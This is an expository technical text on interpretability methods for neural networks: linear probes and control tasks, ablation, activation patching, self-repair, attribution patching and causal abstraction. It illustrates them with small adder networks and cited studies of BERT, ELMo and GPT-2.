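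A result from one untrained network might be a fluke, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares the trained network with 100 untrained ones in a statistical test. The p-value is one plus the number of untrained networks that score at least as well as the trained one, divided by 101. The tests included probes for the sentiment of film reviews in the language model BERT. Probes on every trained layer easily beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the untrained networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The other layers also contained information about parts of speech, but much of it was available in the word embeddings from the start.

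A probe can also score well because it has memorised the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with random labels. They probed ELMo, a language model, for the part of speech of each word. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn those tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

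| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The larger probe scored a tenth of a point higher on the real task, but it was so good at memorising that its score provided little evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was about equally accurate on an untrained network (96.3%) and on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity, measured with the control, was 20.6 points on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

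The random labels must follow the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gave all states at the same position in a chain of reasoning the same random label, because position was the suspected shortcut. When two five-digit numbers are added, each column contains one of 100 digit pairs, and every pair recurs in millions of questions. A suitable control would give each pair one fixed random label. A probe that learned those labels could also memorize the carry for each pair.

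Testing a probe on random labels doesn't replace the check on raw inputs. A linear probe trained only on a and b predicts the carry perfectly but fails on most random labellings of the 100 pairs, so it is highly selective even though it uses nothing the network computed.

Not everyone accepts control tasks as a measure of probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls, but argues that giving each word a fixed random tag creates a task quite unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74% on random tags, although other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper suggests that the representations might contain enough information to solve the random task, so a high control score may not reflect what the probe itself learned.

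A quantity can pass all of these checks and still play no part in the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help with the task. For one type of network, a probe still recovered the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from word vectors learned in earlier training. Small arithmetic networks are usually trained from scratch, but Ravichander and colleagues also found, using artificial data, that networks can encode a property well above chance even when it is noise for the task.

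### Why a failed probe doesn't prove absence

Early studies often took a low probe score to mean that a network didn't represent the property, as Belinkov (2021) notes in the review *Probing Classifiers*. This inference is unsafe. For example, two units that hold a and b contain everything needed to work out the last digit of a + b, but a linear probe on them fails to predict it.

The network's next layer can compute the last digit even though the probe failed to recover it. One ReLU unit computes a + b − 9 and another computes a + b − 10, with negative values set to 0. Both are 0 when the sum is 9 or less, and they are 5 and 4 when the sum is 14. The first minus the second is always the carry, and a + b minus ten times the carry is the last digit.

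A more powerful probe would find the last digit too, but a probe can also be too powerful. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a layer preserves the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Alain and Bengio add that no layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it, so a probe score that rises with depth means that the information has become easier to read, not that new information has appeared. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as rows of computer code, which holds the same information but doesn't help someone who needs to recognize the danger quickly. In arithmetic, the correct carry is always a function of the input, so there is little point in asking whether an early layer "contains" it. A probe's score measures how easily that kind of probe can extract the carry.

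A probe can also fail because the researcher recorded the wrong layer or position, or had too few examples. Many fitting programs penalise large weights, which makes quantities with little variance harder to detect, because a probe needs large weights to pick up a small signal.

*Representation biases*, by Lampinen and colleagues, discusses homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the intermediate results are all present in the machine, but a simple probe can't distinguish them from noise. Nothing suggests that small networks learn anything like it, but it proves that a system can use a quantity without storing it in a readable form.

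### What probes are good for

Probes take little compute. Fitting a linear probe can't get stuck in a false optimum, and one recording of the activations can be used for any number of probes. By comparison, swapping each of 512 units, one at a time, between every ordered pair of 100 inputs would take about five million runs of the network.

Plots and probes are most useful for making comparisons and generating hypotheses. Belinkov thinks absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to defend, but that good controls allow relative ones, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) propose using probes only to suggest which parts of a network might be causally linked to a concept, and then testing the suggestion by other means, such as interventions.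 To study a carry, for example, a researcher could find the layer and position where a probe for it first outperforms its controls, and start intervening there.

A probe's direction is a less reliable guide than its location. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in a language model. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with about 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and about 1% for random features. The probe's weights alone didn't identify the features the model used, but combining the weights with activation statistics found many more of them. Directions can also change with context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information represented as factual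 at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end.

Probes also detect only the features researchers thought to look for, and PCA favours the directions with the most variance. Lampinen and colleagues warn that if researchers use these tools to choose where to intervene, their interventions may confirm the easy features and miss the rest. They recommend listing everything the network can do, then checking which behaviours the known features explain. In their network with two outputs, the dominant feature explains the copying but not the sums modulo 2, so checking both outputs would show that the explanation was incomplete.

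## What do ablation and activation patching establish?

After researchers have used a probe to find where a network might hold a carry, they usually test the location with ablation or activation patching. Ablation removes what a part of the network contributes, and activation patching replaces it with what the same part contributed on another input. Researchers often call the resulting change in output the part's importance, but the change also depends on the value they insert, the inputs they choose and how they measure it.

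### Removing a part

A network can't run with a number missing, so every ablation has to put something in the gap. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write M(x) for the network's output on input x, and M_A(x, a) for its output when part A is held at the value a. They measure the damage by the ablation loss gap:

Δ = average over inputs x of L(M_A(x, a), M(x))

L is a measure of error, such as the squared difference. The formula compares the ablated network with the intact one instead of with the right answers, so an ablation that corrected a mistake would also count as damage.

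The twin adder shows how much the error from an ablation depends on the replacement value. It outputs its first unit, i+j, plus its third unit, k. If we replace the first unit, the error is the difference between i+j and its replacement. The sum of two random digits has a mean of 9 and a variance of 16.5, so replacing the unit with a constant a gives a mean squared error of 16.5 + (9 − a)².

| What replaces the first unit | Mean squared error |
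|---|---|
| Zero | 97.5 |
| The unit's mean, 9 | 16.5 |
| The unit's value on a random other input | 33 |
| The constant that gives the smallest error, also 9 | 16.5 |

Replacing the unit's value with its value on a random input doubles the squared error from 16.5 to 33, because the random value has its own variance. Zeroing the unit produces a much larger error because it makes the output 9 too low on average. That part of the error doesn't reflect the unit's information about the digits. If a unit held 9 on every input, it would carry no such information, yet zeroing it would produce a squared error of 81, while replacing it with its mean would produce none.

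The mean isn't always a safe replacement value either. For example, a network can compute the distance between a digit and 4.5 with one ReLU for the digits above 4.5 and another for those below. Replacing the value of the unit that holds the digit with its mean, 4.5, makes the network output 0, which isn't the correct distance for any digit. The mean squared error is then 8.25, compared with 6 when the replacement is zero and 4 when it is a random other digit. The best constants are 2 and 7, which both make the network output the average distance, 2.5, and reduce the error to 2.

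Li and Janson recommend using the best constant, a method they call optimal ablation. They prove that it gives the smallest gap of any replacement that carries no information about the current input. The gap for a random replacement is the average of the gaps for the values it might take, so it can't be smaller than the gap for the best constant. In the twin adder, 33 is the average of 16.5 + (9 − a)² over all the sums a random input might supply.

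Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond the minimum to "spoofing". Ablation deletes information, but the replacement value may also introduce false information. For example, if the value comes from a random input where i+j is 18, the rest of the adder computes as though i+j were 18. They measured the effect in GPT-2 small, a language model, on a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median attention head or MLP, the minimum damage was 11.1% of the damage from replacing with zero, 33.0% of that from the mean and 17.7% of that from a random input's value, so by their definition most of the damage from the usual ablations was spoofing.

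Optimal ablation requires a search by gradient descent to find the constant, and the result holds only for the set of inputs used in that search. If every value a part can take carries information that later layers use, even the best constant will give those layers slightly wrong information.

None of these replacements reveals what a part represents. An error of 16.5 after mean ablation shows that the twin's output depends on the first unit, but any other quantity with a variance of 16.5, added to the output in the same way, would give the same error.

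### An ablation study of a small adder

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) used ablation to analyse a one-layer transformer with three attention heads that adds two five-digit numbers. A question and its answer, such as 54321+77779=132100, take up 18 positions, numbered 0 to 17. The network produces the answer from left to right and predicts each digit at the position just before that digit.

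In one experiment, they ablated the network one position at a time and recorded the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct digits:

| Position | 0–10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.070 | 0.322 | 0.497 | 0.604 | 0.921 | 1.181 | 1.021 | 0.070 |

Quirke and Barez concluded that the network does the whole addition at positions 11 to 16, one for each digit of the answer. They also found that each position mainly affected one digit. When they ablated position 12, for example, 97 of the 110 wrong answers they list had an error in the second digit alone.

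This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the paper's appendix, the ablation set the residual stream to zero after the network's only layer. By then, attention had already moved information between positions, and a change at one position could affect only the prediction made there. Ablating positions 0 to 10 would have left the answer intact whatever the network had computed at them. The one-digit pattern follows from the design in the same way. (The main text describes the replacement as the mean instead of zero.)

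Ablating the heads is more informative, because any of the three could have mattered. Quirke and Barez replaced each head's output with its mean and tested the network on sums without carries. One head mattered far more than the others, although the paper reports two different sets of losses. The appendix gives 0.016, 4.712 and 0.062 for the three heads, while the main text gives 0.08 for two of the heads and 3.7 for the other, compared with 0.05 without ablation.

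A network that gave each of the ten digits equal probability would have a loss of about 2.3. The losses of 3.7 and 4.7 after ablation are well above that, so the ablated network often gave a wrong digit high probability. This looks like spoofing, since deleting information alone would leave the network to spread its probability evenly.

Quirke and Barez concluded that this head adds the two digits in a column. The ablation is also consistent with a head that only brings the digits together for the MLP to add. Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP works as a lookup table with 60 entries, one for each combination of ten possible digit sums, three states of the next column and two states of the column after that, but they note that they haven't tested this.

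Their account, in which each answer digit depends only on its own column and the two to its right, also predicts that the network will get sums wrong when a carry has to travel further. In 445+555=1000, for example, the thousands digit depends on the units column, three places away. The network did have a high loss on such sums. Because this prediction could have failed, the result supports the account more strongly than the ablation by position does.

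### Transplanting an activation

Activation patching replaces an activation with one that the network produced itself. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on the donor input and store the activation of the chosen part.
2. Start a run on the base input and stop at that part.
3. Overwrite the part's activation with the stored one.
4. Let the rest of the network compute as usual.
5. Compare the output with that of an ordinary run on the base input.

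In the twin adder, the base input (1, 2, 4) gives 7 and the donor input (5, 3, 2) gives 10. Patching the first unit changes its activation from 3 to 8, and the output becomes 8+4=12. Patching the third unit changes its activation from 4 to 2, and the output becomes 3+2=5.

To compare parts, researchers usually divide the change by the difference between the two ordinary outputs:

effect = (patched output − base output) / (donor output − base output)

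An effect of 0 means the patch left the output unchanged, and 1 means it produced the donor's output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses this scale for one of its measures. The first unit has an effect of 5/3, or 1.67, and the third has an effect of −0.67. These numbers are hard to interpret because all three digits differ between the inputs, and the changes partly cancel. With (5, 2, 4) as the donor, only i differs. The first unit's effect is then 1 and the third's is 0, so the effect of i passes entirely through the first unit.

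Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that patching traces only what differs between the two inputs. Patching a part that does the same thing on both has no effect, even if the network depends on it. They recommend using inputs with narrow differences to explore a network, and varying everything a finished account covers to confirm it.

Changing a carry and little else requires a carefully chosen donor. For the base 23+45=68, the donor 29+49=78 has the same last digit in its answer but sends a carry into the tens column. If a patch transplants only the carry, the tens digit of the base answer should change from 6 to 7. A second donor, 21+42=63, serves as a control because it has different units digits but no carry, so the same patch should leave the tens digit at 6. Quirke and colleagues used this kind of control in their later study. Swapping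 in a different carry changed only the digit that depended on it, while swaps that kept the carry the same left that digit unchanged.

### Restoring and corrupting

Most patching experiments pair a clean input, on which the network shows the behaviour being studied, with a corrupted input, on which it doesn't. Patching activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether a part of the network is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching in the other direction, called noising, tests whether the part is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different results.

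For example, the tens column in 45+57 adds up to 9 and passes on a carry because it receives one from the units. In 41+32, the tens column adds up to 7 and receives no carry. Suppose one part of a network records whether the column adds up to 9, another records whether a carry arrives, and a later part produces a carry only if both are true. Restoring either record alone in 41+32 doesn't produce a carry, because the other condition still fails, but corrupting either one in 45+57 removes the carry.

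The reverse happens if two heads deliver the same carry and the network needs only one of them. Restoring one head is enough to produce the carry, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still delivers it.

| How the network combines two parts | Restoring one part | Corrupting one part |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect | The behaviour breaks |
| It needs either one | The behaviour returns | No effect |

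Researchers who test parts one at a time in a single direction can therefore miss half of a mechanism.

Sufficiency is also weak evidence of where the network computes the answer, because a part late in the network has already received the results of everything before it. In any transformer, patching the whole residual stream after the last layer always produces the donor's answer, but this gives no information about how the network computed it.

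### Patching a single route

An ordinary patch affects every later part of the network that uses the changed activation. Path patching sends the donor value to only one of those parts, while the others still receive the base value.

For example, a unit might hold a carry, c, and send it both directly to the output and to a second unit, which triples it and adds the result to the output. The output is then c + 3c = 4c. If c is 0 on the base input and 1 on the donor input, an ordinary patch of the first unit raises the output from 0 to 4. Path patching raises it to 1 if the donor's value goes only to the output, and to 3 if it goes only to the second unit. An ordinary patch would also give 4 in a network where the whole effect went through the second unit, so path patching can distinguish two networks that look the same under an ordinary patch.

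Quirke and colleagues used path patching to find out how a carry reaches the MLP that produces an answer digit. They traced the carry to positions near the end of the question, with several heads delivering it at once, rather than to a finished carry stored at the "=" sign. They don't claim to have shown that any one head selects the digit pair that decides the carry.

### Measuring the change

A transformer gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers can measure a patch's effect on the logits, the probabilities or accuracy, and their ranking of the network's parts can depend on which measure they use.

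Accuracy changes only when the network's top answer changes. If the correct digit leads the runner-up by 3 logits and three heads contribute 1 each, removing any one head reduces the lead to 2 and leaves the answer correct. Each head therefore appears not to matter when measured by accuracy, even though it contributes a third of the logit difference.

The same change in a logit can shift the probability a lot when the answers are nearly tied, but barely at all when one is already much more likely. With two possible answers, adding 2 to the correct answer's logit raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.9%.

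Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences most, and Zhang and Nanda also recommend them, but these differences can be misleading. Suppose the correct answer's logit leads the wrong answer's by 3 on the clean input and trails it by 3 on the corrupted one. On a scale from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean), a patch that breaks the network and leaves the two logits tied would score 0.5, as though it had restored half the behaviour. Checking each logit separately can reveal the damage.

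The results of patching also depend on how researchers corrupt the input. Zhang and Nanda tested two methods on GPT-2 small, replacing a word and adding random noise to its embedding, and found that they identified different attention heads. They suspect that the noise disrupts the network's normal mechanisms, and recommend replacing words. This is easy in arithmetic because one digit can always replace another.

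### When ablation and patching disagree

Imagine a network that computes i+j twice and outputs the larger of the two copies. On ordinary inputs the copies are equal, so the output is simply the sum. If the base sum is 3, changing one copy has these effects:

| What replaces one copy | Output |
|---|---|
| Zero | 3 |
| The mean of the sum, 9 | 9 |
| A donor's sum of 9 | 9 |
| A donor's sum of 1 | 3 |

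Zeroing one copy has no effect on any input, because a sum of two digits is never negative. Someone who zeroed only one copy at a time would conclude that the network uses neither, though zeroing both reduces the output to 0. Patching reveals the copy's influence when the donor's sum is larger than 3 and misses it when the sum is smaller. Mean ablation inserts a 9, so it gives the same result as patching from a donor with a sum of 9. The result here depends on the inserted value, whether it comes from an ablation or a patch.

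The two methods can also disagree when a network simply adds its parts together. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, considers a network that decides between two answers by the sign of a total. Suppose a part contributes its activation times a weight β, and the activation is b on the base input and d on the donor input. The two interventions then change the total by different amounts:

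- Patching changes it by β(d − b).
- Zeroing changes it by −βb.

Patching changes a part's activation by an amount that depends on the contrast between the inputs, while zeroing changes it by an amount that depends only on its activation on the base input. Neither amount limits the other.

Khemais gives an example with only two units, each with a weight of 1. Both units hold −0.5 on the base input, for a total of −1, and 1 on the donor input, for a total of 2. Patching either unit gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which reverses the decision, but zeroing either unit gives −0.5, which leaves it unchanged. Each unit is therefore sufficient to change the answer by the patching test, but not necessary for the original answer by the ablation test.

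Zeroing a unit can change the output even when patching it does not. For example, if a unit's activation is 5 on both inputs, patching it from one input to the other changes nothing, but zeroing it subtracts 5 from the total.

Khemais looked for the same disagreement in small transformers trained to look up values in a list. A marker in the input indicated whether the key was real or a scrambled version that the network first had to decode. In one of these networks, patching the output of the first layer's MLP changed the answer in 85% of cases. After Khemais removed the relevant directions from the weights of the same MLP, the network still answered 57% of the affected questions correctly. Almost all the wrong answers were the ones it would give if it skipped the decoding step. The ablation therefore damaged the expected step, but far less than the patching result would suggest. The patching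 figures come from only 20 pairs of inputs, and the task isn't arithmetic.

The theory assumes that removing one part leaves the contributions of the others unchanged. This assumption fails when a later part uses the removed part's output. Across 39 ablations in five of the lookup networks, the theory's predictions became less accurate as this interaction grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83. Khemais first thought that a fixed amount of interaction separated good predictions from bad ones, but that cutoff didn't separate them in new ablations.

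Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact formula for how interaction separates the two directions of patching:

effect of corrupting = effect of restoring + interaction

When the network with two copies has a clean sum of 9 and a corrupted sum of 3, restoring one copy raises the output from 3 to 9, an effect of 6. Corrupting one copy leaves the output at 9, an effect of 0, so the interaction is −6. If the network output the smaller copy instead, restoring one copy would have an effect of 0 and corrupting one would have an effect of 6, so the interaction would be +6. In the twin adder, the interaction is always 0 because the output is a plain sum.

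Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction vanishes if the later layers respond linearly, and that the limit on its size shrinks as the clean and corrupted activations get closer. This is another reason to choose similar inputs. In GPT-2 small, on sentences with two names, the two directions gave almost the same ranking of attention heads (correlation 0.92) when the corrupted sentence just swapped the names. When it replaced all the names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

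Patching looks more dependable than it is on some small networks. Tracr turns hand-written programs into transformer weights, and researchers use the resulting networks to test methods for finding circuits. In 99 of 129 such networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any part or pair of inputs. A method that works well on these networks may do worse on a trained network.

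### Backups that switch on

In the network with two copies, both copies are always active. A trained network can also contain a backup that does nothing until another part fails. Researchers call this self-repair, though the network doesn't learn anything new during the run, because the backup comes later in the network and is only responding to a changed input.

Three units are enough to build an example. The main unit holds i+j, and a backup unit holds i+j minus the main unit's value, with negative results set to 0. The third unit is dead and always holds 0. The output is the sum of all three.

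| Units set to zero | Output when i+j is 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Main | 7 |
| Backup | 7 |
| Dead | 7 |
| Main and backup | 0 |
| Main and dead | 7 |

Suppose a network has a main unit, a backup that takes over only when the main unit is ablated, and a dead unit that does nothing. In the intact network, the backup and the dead unit both hold 0 on every input, so no plot or probe can tell them apart, and neither can ablating or patching them one at a time. The main unit also looks dispensable when it is ablated alone, because the backup replaces it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that cases like this exist. To detect them, they ablate the main part first, then ablate each remaining part as well and see which effects have grown.

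The best-known real example comes from GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", and three attention heads do much of the copying of that name to the output. The logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by 2.57. Gong and colleagues report that removing all three heads changes this difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

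Gong and colleagues tested whether their method could find the eight backups among the other heads. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When they first removed three unrelated heads, which did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. The method therefore depends on the analyst already knowing the main heads.

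Self-repair usually weakens the effect of an ablation without hiding it completely. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which backup components made up for about 70% of the loss. An explanation of how the network handles ordinary inputs can leave out a dormant backup, which contributes nothing on those inputs, but an explanation meant to predict the results of ablations needs to include it.

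### Redundant heads in addition networks

Quirke and colleagues found a great deal of redundancy in their addition networks. In the networks they examined closely, no single node (a head or MLP at one position) was necessary for the carry, but removing a whole group of nodes with the same role caused errors. The difference between the effects of removing one node and removing the group grew as the numbers got longer.

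They also tested whether the nodes they had identified were sufficient together. In a network that added five-digit numbers, they kept 48 of the 152 nodes and ablated the rest:

| Nodes kept | Replacement for the other nodes | Share of the original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| The 48 identified nodes | Their means | 94% |
| The 48 identified nodes | Values from random other inputs | 62% |
| 48 random nodes | Either | 0% |

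The random sets show that the choice of nodes matters. But the same 48 nodes look nearly sufficient with one replacement value and far from sufficient with the other, so a sufficiency figure means little without the replacement value.

The same test showed that their account of subtraction was incomplete. In a network that both added and subtracted six-digit numbers, the identified nodes preserved 89% of the accuracy on addition, but only about 50% on subtractions with a positive answer and 37% on those with a negative one. The missing nodes were attention heads in the last layer that pass along the borrow, subtraction's equivalent of a carry. The original search missed these heads because it ablated nodes one at a time, and removing any one of them had little effect.

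Restoring about ten of these nodes brought subtraction back to at least 94%, while restoring random nodes helped little until about 80 were restored. Patching the heads as a group changed the answer digit in every case where the donor had a different borrow and in no others. Patching any single head had almost no effect.

In an eight-digit network, one head, rather than three, delivered the borrow, so redundancy varies between networks that perform the same task. Quirke and colleagues ran the sufficiency tests on only one trained network of each type, so it is unclear how typical the percentages are.

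### Estimating patches from gradients

Patching every part separately takes at least one run per part. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the network's gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes. If δ is the difference between the donor's activation and the base's, the estimate is

estimated effect = gradient × δ

Estimating a patch's effect by multiplying the gradient by the change in activation treats the output as a linear function of the activation. Suppose the output is the square of a unit whose activation is 3 on the base input and 5 on the donor input. The true effect of the patch is 25 − 9 = 16. The gradient at 3 is 6 and the activation changes by 2, so the estimate is 6 × 2 = 12.

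Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½ × curvature × δ². In the example, the curvature is 2 and the term is 4, which raises the estimate from 12 to the correct value of 16. They also divide the size of this term by the size of the original estimate to get a warning score, here 4/12, or 0.33. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Researchers can then compute the correction only for the parts with high scores.

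Zhang and Wang found that most of the error came from the response of the later layers, not from the curvature of the patched part. The curvature measured across the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Splitting a large change into several small steps improved the correction further. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in a language model with eight billion parameters.

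Small arithmetic networks rarely need this gradient-based shortcut, since running every patch takes little compute, and it works poorly for carries. Quirke and colleagues moved the carry signal gradually from one value to the other and found that the answer digit changed in a step. The output is nearly flat on either side of a step, so both the gradient and the curvature are close to zero. An estimate made there would miss the carry's effect, and the warning score might not flag the error. An ordinary patch crosses the step and changes the digit.

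## How is a whole proposed algorithm tested?

Ablation and patching can show that a part of a network matters, but testing a proposed algorithm requires more exact predictions. If a network adds i and j, then adds k, replacing its stored value of i+j with 9 should make it output 9+k. Researchers can test such predictions using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple model faithfully summarizes a complicated system. They make the same change in the algorithm and in the network, then check whether the outputs agree.

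### Matching an algorithm to a network

Geiger and colleagues divide the work into three stages: writing down an algorithm, assigning its variables to parts of the network, and swapping activations. Their example is the sum of three digits. The algorithm takes the form of a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one:

- S = i + j
- W = k
- output = S + W

Anyone can intervene on these variables as in Pearl's equations.

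For the three-unit adder, the second stage assigns S to the first hidden unit and W to the third, and leaves out the second unit. It also needs an alignment map, which gives the value of S that each activation stands for. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) derives this map from ordinary runs. On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3, so the first unit's activation on that input stands for 3. A unit that holds only i can't stand for S, because it has the same activation on (1, 2, 3) and (1, 5, 3), but S is 3 on the first input and 6 on the second.

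### Making the same swap in both

The third stage is the interchange intervention. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the donor is (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, S is 9 on the donor, and running the base with S set to 9 gives 9+3=12. In the network, the same swap changes the first unit from 3 to 9. The original adder still outputs 6 because it reads only its second unit, while the twin outputs 12 because it adds its first and third units.

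| Variable taken from the donor | Unit patched | Algorithm's output | Original adder | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | First | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| W | Third | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| S and W | First and third | 15 | 6 | 15 |

A single mismatch refutes the hypothesis that the original adder keeps S in its first unit. Patching the second unit gives 15 and patching the third gives 6, so no other single unit of the original holds S either. A rival algorithm, which adds all three digits in one step and keeps the total in the second unit, predicts 15 when the total comes from the donor. The original outputs 15 after that swap, and the twin outputs 6.

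The test can also reject an algorithm that matches the network's output on every input. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x and y. Its three ReLU units compute x − y, y − x and x + y, and the output is half their total. The researchers simplify this network to an algorithm that decides which number is larger and then outputs that number. With (3, 5) as the base and (9, 2) as the donor, patching the first two units changes them from 0 and 2 to 7 and 0, and the network outputs (7+0+8)/2 = 7.5. The algorithm, given the donor's decision that the first number is larger, outputs the base's first number, 3. The network is better described as adding the gap between the numbers to their sum and halving the result, which predicts 7.5.

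### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks rarely match an algorithm after every swap, so researchers report the share of matches:

interchange intervention accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[net(b, d) = alg(b, d)]

Here net(b, d) is the network's output on base b after the swap from donor d, and alg(b, d) is the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all n pairs tested. If the base and donor are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and the formula gives ordinary accuracy on the task.

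The adders have 1,000 possible inputs, which make a million ordered pairs of base and donor. When we test whether the first unit holds S, the twin scores 100% and the original scores 6.7%. The original scores above 0% because the donor's i+j sometimes equals the base's. In those cases the algorithm predicts no change, so a unit that does nothing passes. Geiger and colleagues (2021) call a pair "impactful" if the swap should change the algorithm's output. On impactful pairs alone, the original scores 0%.

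### Variables spread over several units

Patching whole units works only if each variable has its own units, which there is no reason to expect in a residual stream. In the rotated stream that stores the digits (3, 4) as (−1.4, 4.8), the next layer multiplies the two coordinates by −0.2 and 1.4 and adds the results to get 7. A donor with the digits (5, 2) has the activations (1.4, 5.2). If the network represents the two digits separately and then adds them, taking the first digit from the donor should give 5+4=9, but patching the first coordinate gives 6.44 and patching the second gives 7.56.

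The algorithm is correct, but its variables don't correspond to individual units. If we undo the rotation, the base becomes (3, 4) and the donor (5, 2). Swapping the first number gives (5, 4), rotating forward again gives (−0.2, 6.4), and the next layer computes 0.04 + 8.96 = 9.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, call this a distributed interchange intervention. In one line, the patched activation is

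h′ = h_b + R Rᵀ (h_d − h_b)

where h_b and h_d are the base and donor activations, and the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. The formula replaces whatever lies along those directions and leaves the rest alone. In the example, R has a single column, (0.6, 0.8). The donor differs from the base by (2.8, 0.4), which amounts to 2 along that direction, exactly the difference between the digits 5 and 3.

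Nobody knows the right directions in a trained network beforehand. Distributed alignment search finds them by gradient descent:

1. Pick a layer and a number of dimensions for each variable, and start from an arbitrary rotation.
2. Rotate the base and donor activations, swap the chosen coordinates, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
3. Measure how far the network's output is from the output that the algorithm predicts.
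4. Adjust the rotation to reduce that error, and repeat with new pairs.

The search changes only the rotation, keeping the network's weights and the algorithm fixed. Unlike a linear probe, which is trained for prediction, the rotation is trained to control the output. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses the method to look for the variables of an addition algorithm in Llama, a large language model.

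### A network that compares pairs

The 2023 study tested the method on a small ReLU network that had learned hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. Each object is a random vector, and the network answered perfectly even for vectors it had never seen.

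Geiger and colleagues compared three algorithms. One works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Another works out only the first pair's result before the final step, and the last simply keeps the identity of the first object. All three solve the task, so the network's answers can't distinguish them. They also tried alignments restricted to whole units, either by searching through groups of neighbouring units or by taking the units closest to the learned rotation. The best scores in the first hidden layer were:

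| Alignment | Both pairs' results | First pair's result | First object's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rotation | 100% | 99% | 52% |
| Search over groups of units | 60% | 64% | 50% |
| Units closest to the rotation | 73% | 60% | 46% |

With two possible answers, guessing would score about 50%. A rotation shows that the network behaves exactly as if it compares the pairs separately, but someone who tested only whole units would have concluded that it doesn't. By the third layer, even the rotation scored close to 50% for the two results, perhaps because the network had already combined them.

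The scores for the learned rotation are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of three attempts and was measured on the same data that trained the rotation. To check the method, Geiger and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks that performed the task no better than chance. In small networks, the search also scored no better than chance. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, the score rose above chance, because the search had much more random structure to choose from. The result therefore depends on how flexible the alignment map is allowed to be, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) includes that choice in its definition of abstraction.

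A perfect score also doesn't prove that the network has computed the variable. An adder could hold i, j and k in separate units and add all three at the output. If we assign S, the sum i+j, to the first two units together, every swap gives the donor's i+j plus the base's k, as predicted. The accuracy is 100% because the two units carry everything needed to compute S, even though the addition happens only in the output layer. Similarly, a linear probe can add two digits that a layer has only brought together.

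Geiger and colleagues checked whether the subspace for the first pair's result held the objects themselves instead of the result of comparing them. They trained a second rotation inside the subspace and tried to swap only the identity of the first object. Accuracy stayed at 50% to 51%, so the subspace appeared to hold the result and not the objects. The check came out differently in BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A subspace that seemed to encode whether one word implies another (as "taxi" implies "car") could be split to reveal the identity of a word, with an accuracy of 97% to 98%.

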